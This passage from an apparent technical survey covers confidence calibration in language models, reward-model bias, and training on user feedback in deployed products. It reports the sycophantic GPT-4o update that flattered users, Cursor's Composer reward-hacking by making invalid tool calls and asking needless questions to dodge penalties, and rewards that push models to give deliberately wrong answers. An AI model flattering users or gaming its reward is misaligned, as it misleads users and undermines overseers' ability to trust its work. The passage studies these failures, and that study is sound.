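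Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. The ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on similar questions because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already very high. Accuracy after training was 63 per cent, so an average gap of 37 points means that the model stated close to 100 per cent confidence on nearly everything. The AUROC was 0.50, so the stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

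Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested eight rewards that give a model no incentive to answer wrongly. The reward for correctness alone tended to produce the most overconfidence. The tests used small versions of Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. The four models that Jin and colleagues measured are similar in size, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but their uncorrected ECE varies widely, from 0.06 to 0.34. These results don't show how well calibrated the largest commercial models are.

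### Why reward models favour confident answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the reward model was a cause of overconfidence. They first compared two open models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. The scores varied widely before training and clustered near 10 afterwards.

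The team then took responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each. They added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the response was the worse of its original pair. Dhuliawala and colleagues used one of these models, ArmoRM, for judgements in their adaptive decoding experiments.

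This is good evidence that the scores are biased, but weaker evidence of why. As Leng and colleagues note, the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so "Confidence: 2" is unfamiliar text. The bias may come from annotators' preference for assertive answers or from an accident of how the reward model generalises. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports a related result for ordinary wording. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82 and answers with hedges −1.86. Training on those scores would discourage hedging, but it would also favour plain statements over emphatic ones.

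Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. For Llama 3 8B, this lowered the ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy adjusts the reward during PPO:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of these scores, and s is the stated confidence. If the average is 0.5, a response that scores 1 receives 1.4 when the model states 90 per cent confidence and 0.6 when it states 10 per cent. A response that scores 0 receives −0.4 at 90 per cent confidence and +0.4 at 10 per cent.

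Neither remedy needs answers labeled as right or wrong, which makes both easier to apply. But both treat a high reward or a human preference as a sign that an answer is correct. If people prefer a false answer, either remedy will teach the model to state high confidence in it.

A biased reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because Damani et al. and Tan et al. found severe overconfidence after training with a program that checked answers instead of a reward model. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0 whatever confidence the model stated, so the reward did not discourage it from claiming to be certain.

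### Rewards built on scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the reward for correctness:

R = a − (q − a)²

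Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the chance that the answer is right, so the best choice is q = p. For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 90 per cent earns 0.45 on average and stating 70 per cent earns 0.49. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

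The Brier score alone would not achieve this. Its expected penalty at q = p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for that answer but zero for a certainly wrong answer given with 0 per cent confidence, so a model could avoid all penalties by answering "Unknown" to everything with 0 per cent confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier score brings part of the problem back. The expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so on those questions a deliberately wrong answer given with 0 per cent confidence earns a higher reward.

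Tan and colleagues found this in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some source documents removed, and measured accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

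The double weight lowered accuracy most on the hard questions, as the algebra predicts. But the same reward barely lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another. The formula shows whether a reward creates a bad incentive, but not how much that incentive will affect the trained model. A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good results either, since one of the rewards that should have preserved accuracy cut it from 53 to 33 per cent on the easy problems in the second mathematics set.

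Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026. A right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Suppose the examiner draws t at random after the model states its confidence c, and counts the answer only if c exceeds t. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the average rewards for right and wrong answers are

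right: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
wrong: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues use. Other weights penalise overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence, so a developer can choose which way the model should err.

The table compares this reward with the alternatives for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA. The last column is an average over six other sets of questions.

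| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On mathematics it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

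The separate classifier is a second language model that learns to predict whether the first one's answer is right. It performed nearly as well as the Brier reward in most of these tests and didn't change the answering model's weights, though running two large models takes a lot of compute. Prompting helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

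The Brier reward corrects confidence through a policy update, which changes the weights that produce both the answer and the stated probability. The labels in these experiments came from answer keys. Human judgements could replace them, but only if people checked whether each answer was right.

### Making probabilities less extreme during training

Jin and colleagues also change the weights, but they work on token probabilities. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift, written together as α, where temperature scaling has a single T. It then solves two nested problems:

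choose α to maximise the average entropy of the predictions on held-out questions,
where the weights θ(α) minimise the training loss under that α

CALM uses bilevel optimisation. The outer problem makes the model's predictions less extreme by raising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. The inner problem keeps the model predicting the answers in its training data. Solving this exactly would require second derivatives across billions of weights, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients.

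The table shows the results when the researchers trained on Alpaca and tested on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM improved calibration on all four models, whereas a temperature fitted on Alpaca worsened it on two. CALM's gain on Mistral was large, but it came with an 8-point drop in accuracy, which temperature scaling never lowers. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. When the training and test questions were of the same kind, a single temperature gave a lower ECE than CALM on every model. Temperature scaling is therefore the better first choice for a developer who knows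 what users will ask and has labelled examples.

The entropy objective does not use information about which answers are right. It helps because these models start out overconfident, and it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident unless the inner problem prevented this. The method still used labels indirectly, since Jin and colleagues chose its hyperparameters to get a low ECE.

### Selective prediction

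Many applications need confidence mainly to decide which answers to use and which to pass to a person, an approach called selective prediction. The system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those questions.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for separating right answers from wrong ones with a confidence threshold. A model that gives every answer 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated if 70 per cent of its answers are right, yet no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A model that states 60 per cent on every right answer and 50 per cent on every wrong one is badly calibrated, but rejecting answers below 55 per cent would remove all its errors.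 Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it rescales the confidences without changing their order.

Their method, RLSR, rewards the order directly. It pools the responses to a batch of questions and ranks them from least to most confident. If there are N responses, the one at rank r has the weight

α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

A right answer gets a reward of +α and a wrong one −α, where the weight α increases with the response's confidence rank. With four responses, the weights from least to most confident are about 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for an error is about eight times as large for the most confident response as for the least confident. These weights come from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate as the system goes from answering only its most confident question to answering them all.

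Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with three different rewards. The last column gives accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model was most confident.

| Reward | AURC (lower is better) | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

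The Brier reward gave much better calibration, and RLSR gave much better selection. Among questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, average stated confidence with RLSR was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 with the Brier reward. The Brier reward is the better choice for a developer who will show users a probability, while one who will only apply a threshold has reason to prefer RLSR.

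The evidence from a harder test is weaker. Luo and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models on medical examination questions, using half of the questions to choose thresholds meant to give 75 per cent accuracy on the other half. The model trained only on correctness could not reach the target at any threshold, with or without temperature scaling. RLSR reached 78.9 per cent and the Brier reward 72.2 per cent, but they answered only 3.0 and 1.4 per cent of the 1,273 test questions, or about 38 and 18 questions. The Brier reward would have met the target with one more correct answer.

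## User feedback in deployed products

Most of the experiments on reward models, decoding and calibration used fixed sets of judgements, often produced by a program or a language model. A company with a live product also constantly receives reactions from its users, which it can train on or use to decide which version of the system to keep.

### Selection by feedback

In selection by feedback, the developer uses feedback to choose which candidate model to keep, without training any of the candidates on it. The candidates may be checkpoints from one training run, models trained with different hyperparameters, or finished versions ready for release. Companies often compare them with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and measures how each group reacts.

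Choosing the highest-scoring model is still a form of optimisation. Suppose five candidate models are equally good on average, and their scores on a metric are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The highest score will be an average of 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for two candidates and 1.54 for ten. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and errors in the metric matter in the same way.

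If the metric is a sum of independent parts, the winner's expected lead in part i is

1.16 · σᵢ² / σ

where σᵢ² is the variance of that part and σ is the standard deviation of the whole metric. Suppose σ is 1, and that 50 per cent of the variance comes from real quality, 30 per cent from how much a candidate flatters its users, and 20 per cent from the luck of a small test. The winner then leads by 0.58 in quality, 0.35 in flattery and 0.23 in luck. The lead from luck disappears after release, so the winner will usually do worse than its test suggested. The flattery remains.

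Testing on more users removes the effect of luck, but users' approval still rewards flattery. The chosen model's expected leads are then 0.65 in quality and 0.39 in flattery, so the larger test yields a better model that also flatters more. Correcting for flattery requires a separate measure of it that doesn't depend on users' approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no such measure in its release process when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave a much fuller account on 2 May.

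According to the second post, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably trained a reward model to predict the clicks, though it doesn't say so.

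OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably made the shift larger. These are two separate effects, and the example with responses A, B and C can show both. Suppose C is the flattering answer. The primary reward gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and −1, while the thumbs reward gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5 and the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimal policies are:

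| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 21.2% | 78.3% | 0.5% |
| Half primary, half a signal that scores every response 0 | 41.3% | 56.2% | 2.5% |
| Half primary, half thumbs | 29.3% | 65.8% | 4.9% |

Shifting half of the primary reward's weight to a signal that carries no information makes the flattering answer, C, about five times as likely. The thumbs reward favors C, which nearly doubles its probability again. B is still by far the most likely answer in every row, so a test that looked only at the most common answer would detect no problem.

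Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The evaluations used to approve releases did not track sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

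The A/B test was a poor check on this change because the model had already been trained partly on thumbs ratings. If that training had taught the model to earn more thumbs-ups through flattery, the rise in thumbs-ups would look like an improvement. Side-by-side preferences and usage might have revealed a problem that thumbs ratings didn't, but users can also prefer flattery in a direct comparison, and a short test can't measure how they feel about it after a month.

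The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Feedback had by then entered the system in several ways:

| Step | Feedback | Route |
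|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Thumbs from ChatGPT users | Weights |
| A/B test before release | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Choice among candidate models |
| Hands-on testing | Expert testers' impressions | Choice among candidate models, though the A/B test outweighed it |
| New system prompt | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals | A setting, with the weights unchanged |
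| Rollback | The same signals | Choice among models |

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part", but neither post proves this. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback doesn't isolate the cause, because it removed all the changes at once. A better test would be to train the same model again without the thumbs reward and compare the two, but OpenAI doesn't report one in either post. The incident is therefore strong evidence that user metrics can favour a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs caused the sycophancy.

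The two posts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI had written in its first post that it generally uses signals such as these ratings to teach its models. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another part of training, for instance to select examples.

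OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. The last is probably the most useful, because it lets testers' judgement count against a metric that may share the model's faults.

### Training on accepted code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses accepted and rejected suggestions as feedback to retrain the model. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company gets a lot of feedback.

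In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Kalai and colleagues' confidence quiz creates the same incentive, but it rewards correct answers instead of accepted suggestions. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

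The policy gradient needs responses from the current policy, and only real programmers can accept or reject them. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before the next training step. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The method needs no reward model, because the programmer's reaction supplies the reward.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If 28 per cent is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 790 in the same situations and have about 303 accepted, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Most of the improvement would then come from withholding unwanted suggestions, which is valuable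 in an editor but different from writing better code.

A company can get a similar effect without retraining the model that writes the suggestions. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which found that Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15 per cent. Jain's best guess is that the filter predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, though nobody outside GitHub knew what it had been trained on. With either method, a programmer would notice only that bad suggestions had become rarer.

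Acceptance is an imperfect signal of a suggestion's quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source reconstruction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A good suggestion is therefore counted as rejected if the programmer spends 11 seconds reading it. Acceptance can also overstate quality, because the programmer may delete the code a minute later.

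Some companies therefore also measure how much suggested code programmers keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate and produced 20 per cent more characters that programmers accepted and retained. A model could raise its acceptance rate by offering only short, obvious completions, but that would tend to reduce the number of retained characters. GitHub uses these figures to describe the model, which does not imply that it trained the model on them. For a related Copilot model that suggests edits, GitHub used reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge.

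### Real-time training in 2026

In March 2026, Cursor reported that it had extended the method from Tab to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives one of the more detailed public accounts of how a company trains on its users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the team collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. The team then runs the new checkpoint through its own evaluations and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

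The cycle combines two routes: users' reactions change the weights, and evaluations determine whether the updated model is released. A useful difference from the GPT-4o process is that this check before release doesn't rely on the reactions used to train the model.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are small and were reported without margins of error. They are also harder to interpret because users may have complained less simply because they waited less.

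Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking on live users. In the first, the team discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Invalid calls therefore carried no penalty, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking a question instead of editing the code. Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by staying silent, which earns 0, but making a suggestion has a higher expected reward once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed the trend through monitoring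 and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to sustain, because people with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They add that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet. Programmers notice broken tool calls and needless questions because these stop them from finishing a task. But many ChatGPT users liked flattering answers, so their reactions gave OpenAI little warning before the launch. Live feedback probably works better for code, where bad edits tend to cause visible problems, than for personal advice.

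These cases come from a running product, where the model, the users and the reward all change together. They show that training on user reactions can teach a model to avoid being judged, but they can't show how often this happens or how large the effect would be if everything else were held fixed.

Cursor trains its models on synthetic tasks as well as user reactions. *Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many of these tasks for that model as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, the company removes a feature from a working program and rewards the model for rebuilding it so that the program's tests pass.

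### A router trained on user choices

Feedback can also train a component that doesn't write answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

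This feedback changes the router's weights, not those of the answering models, but it can still change what users receive. Suppose the fast model gives response B with probability 0.30 and the reasoning model with probability 0.76. If the router sends a share s of messages to the reasoning model, the chance of B is 0.30 + 0.46s. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the router raised the use of reasoning models among Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 per cent. If those figures are treated as shares of messages, the chance of B would rise from 0.33 to 0.41.

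Switching between models is an ambiguous signal, because a user who switches from the reasoning model to the fast one may have found the answer poor or got tired of waiting. Few users switch at all. The Decoder argues that most people don't know that ChatGPT contains several models, and according to Altman's figures, under 1 per cent of free users used reasoning models before the router arrived. A router that learns from switching therefore learns mainly from an unusual minority, unless the other signals correct for it.

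OpenAI soon gave users more control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported the new manual options in August 2025, along with Altman's prediction that most people would want Auto. Over the following year, OpenAI removed automatic routing from most of the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, lose automatic switching to the reasoning model |
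| 17 March 2026 | On paid plans such as Plus and Pro, automatic switching becomes an option in a configuration menu |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro users lose automatic switching, except for safety |

User behaviour seems to have influenced the first removal as well as the router's training. According to the release note, the aim was to "maximize choice". The Decoder, relaying a report by WIRED, says OpenAI cited feedback showing that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

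If the source is right, the router did well on some of the signals it was trained on but hurt a metric the company valued more. A user may prefer a slow, correct answer when comparing it with another, but still give up waiting for the next one.

By October 2026 little of the original router remained for individual customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT on Plus and Pro no longer moves to a higher level of thinking for a complex request, even if the user asks it to "think harder", though it can still switch for safety. ChatGPT Business keeps a setting that allows automatic extra thinking, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes an "Auto Router" that an organisation's administrators can direct to a smaller reasoning model. OpenAI doesn't say in these help pages whether user choices still train any of these automatic features.

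### Thinking time and retired models

OpenAI has also used feedback to set the default amount of thinking, which matters more with less automatic routing. On 10 January 2026 it lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because, according to the release notes, it had observed that users preferred faster responses. After further testing, it reduced Standard slightly more on 3 February. The January change had also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

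Here OpenAI used feedback to choose a setting. A customer who got a shallower answer in mid-January could easily have suspected a new model, but OpenAI had only shortened the thinking time. The reason it gave concerns speed. Users notice speed at once but are less likely to notice an error that longer thinking would have caught, so a comparison of user preferences will tend to undervalue thinking time. OpenAI says it runs experiments to find a balance between speed and quality, but it doesn't explain in the notes how it measures quality.

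Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026) reports that OpenAI first planned to remove GPT-4o, then restored it after Plus and Pro subscribers said they relied on it for creative work and liked its conversational tone. OpenAI said this feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but did not specify whether this happened through training, the system prompt or the designers' own choices. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, citing usage data showing that only about 0.1 per cent of daily users still chose it.

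The complaints showed how strongly some subscribers felt, which the usage figure could not show because it only counted how many people chose the model. The figure also depends on how OpenAI presented the choice, since GPT-4o was by then an older option that people had to select for themselves. It is good evidence that few people would notice the removal, but it doesn't reliably show which model users would have preferred in a side-by-side test.

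## Where a policy update ends and a setting begins

When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, users received different answers from the same weights. Other changes alter the weights and do nothing that a setting couldn't do. Whether a use of feedback counts as a policy update therefore depends on the definition, and there are two obvious candidates:

- By mechanism, feedback updates the policy if it alters the language model's weights.
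- By effect, feedback updates the policy if it can alter which responses are more probable than which.

DPO meets both definitions when it makes B more likely than A, while choosing a temperature for single-token responses meets neither. Other cases meet only one of the definitions.

### Temperature stored in the weights

The last step in computing the logits multiplies the model's final hidden state, h, by an output matrix, W. As Dhuliawala and colleagues write it, sampling at temperature T uses the softmax of Wh/T. But

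(W/T)h = Wh/T

so a developer can divide every number in W by T, save the result as a new model and sample from it at a temperature of 1. The new model gives every token exactly the probability that the old one gave it at temperature T. (If the layer adds a constant to each logit, the developer has to divide those constants too. Some models also use W to read their input, and these need a separate copy.)

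Suppose users' ratings lead a developer to choose a temperature of T = 0.5. If the server applies this temperature to each request, it is a setting. If the developer instead doubles the output matrix W, the feedback has changed hundreds of millions of weights in a typical 8-billion-parameter model, so the change is a policy update by mechanism. Both methods give tokens A, B and C the same probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

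The effect definition handles this case better, but taken literally, it would count an ordinary temperature change as a policy update when responses are longer. In the earlier example of a response that starts with X or Y, lowering the temperature to 0.5 made X with the more likely of its two endings more probable than Y.

However, no temperature can make X's less likely ending the more likely one. A better version of the effect definition would require that feedback be able to make any response more likely than any other. This rules out temperature changes. Retraining roughly meets the requirement, although a real model can't set every probability independently.

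### Best-of-4 and the retrained model

Best-of-4 sampling with a perfect judge gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.206, 0.760 and 0.034, the same as reinforcement learning with β = 0.5. It is a policy update by effect but not by mechanism, because the language model's weights don't change. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* describes the procedure as sampling from a new policy. The judge is often a reward model trained on human comparisons, so feedback may still have changed the judge's weights, but the judge doesn't generate the answers.

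The match between the two methods holds only for one prompt at a time. If B starts with probability p and only B earns a reward, best-of-n has the same result as reinforcement learning when

exp(1/β) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (1 − p)ⁿ · (1 − p) / p

For n = 4 and p = 0.3, this gives a β of 0.5001. The equivalent β is 0.64 on a prompt where B starts at 0.1 and 0.31 on one where B starts at 0.6. Best-of-4 therefore behaves like weaker training on some prompts and stronger on others, whereas a developer normally trains with one β for all prompts.

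With more than two reward values, there may be no equivalent β at all. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two distributions are identical for single-token responses whose rewards never tie. The rewards need a maximum, b, and must satisfy

P(reward ≤ l) = exp( (l − b) / (β(n − 1)) ), for l up to b

In other words, the amounts by which responses fall short of the best possible reward must follow an exponential distribution, and we have no reason to expect this of a real reward model.

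Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the difference per token shrinks to zero as responses get longer, provided each token depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text and the reward is a sum of local scores. But the number of draws has to grow exponentially with length. At a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, a 100-token response would need e¹⁰ draws, or about 22,000, so replacing a heavily retrained model this way is impractical.

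### A module that only picks temperatures

The temperature module in Adaptive Decoding learns from preference pairs while the language model stays frozen. Feedback changes the module's weights, so whether this is a policy update under the mechanism definition depends on whether the module counts as part of the model. Dhuliawala and colleagues call it a layer added to the model, and write that the approach could turn other hyperparameters into model parameters too. An engineer who ran the same module on a separate server could also call it a setting that adjusts itself.

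The module is not a policy update in its effect, because it can't change the order in which next tokens rank by probability. This holds even when the system draws the temperature at random. Each token's probability is then an average over the available temperatures, and the tokens rank in the same order at every temperature.

| Case | Does feedback alter the language model's weights? | Could feedback put any response first? |
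|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | Yes | Yes, roughly |
| Temperature applied to each request | No | No |
| Temperature stored in the output matrix | Yes | No |
| Best-of-n with a judge | No | Yes, with enough draws |
| Module that picks temperatures | Only if the module is part of the model | No |

### Temperature as a special reward

Temperature and reinforcement learning also have a formal connection. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the reward is a constant c times the log-probability that the reference model already gives the response:

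r(y) = c · log π_ref(y)

The optimum is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (c/β) log π_ref(y) ) / Z = π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) / Z

Sampling whole responses at temperature T raises their probabilities to the power 1/T, so it has the same effect as the policy update when T = β/(β + c). With β = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. Squaring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, as before.

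*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the case c = 1, where the exponent is 1 + 1/β. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) had already studied the same reward as a way for a model to improve without outside labels.

Human judgements don't appear in this reward. A developer who tunes the temperature from feedback uses people's opinions of A, B and C only to choose c. A value of c between −β and 0 flattens the distribution. A value below −β makes the exponent negative and would put C first and A last, which no positive temperature can do.

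### Single tokens and whole responses

The temperature setting in an ordinary API rescales the probabilities at every token, while whole-response sharpening rescales them once, over complete responses (*Power-SMC*, 2026). The two therefore differ for responses longer than one token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature samples from the sharpened distribution over whole responses.

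The example with X and Y shows the difference:

| Response | Original | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole response squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, likelier ending | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| X, other ending | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Squaring the probabilities of whole responses preserves their ranking. The temperature setting instead squares X's total probability of 0.6 at the first token, before it is split between two endings. The odds of X over Y are 2.25 with the temperature setting and 1.17 with whole-response sharpening.

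Tomihari and Sato give an exact formula for this gap. Let α be the exponent, and H_α the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible endings are. The odds under whole-response sharpening equal the odds under the temperature setting multiplied by

exp( (1 − α)(H_α(endings after X) − H_α(endings after Y)) )

For α = 2, exp(−H₂) is the chance that two independent draws produce the same ending. After X, whose endings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. After Y, it is 1. Multiplying 2.25 by 0.52 gives 1.17. A system would therefore have to compute the probabilities of all possible endings before choosing the first token, which would take far too much computation for real text.

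The distribution produced by a temperature setting is still the KL-regularised optimum for some reward. That reward is c times the sum of the response's log-probability and the Rényi entropies at each step, so it includes a bonus for passing through steps where the next token is uncertain. But by the formula behind DPO, any distribution over the same responses is the optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref), so being an optimum doesn't make the temperature setting a policy update in any useful sense.

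### What sharpening achieves

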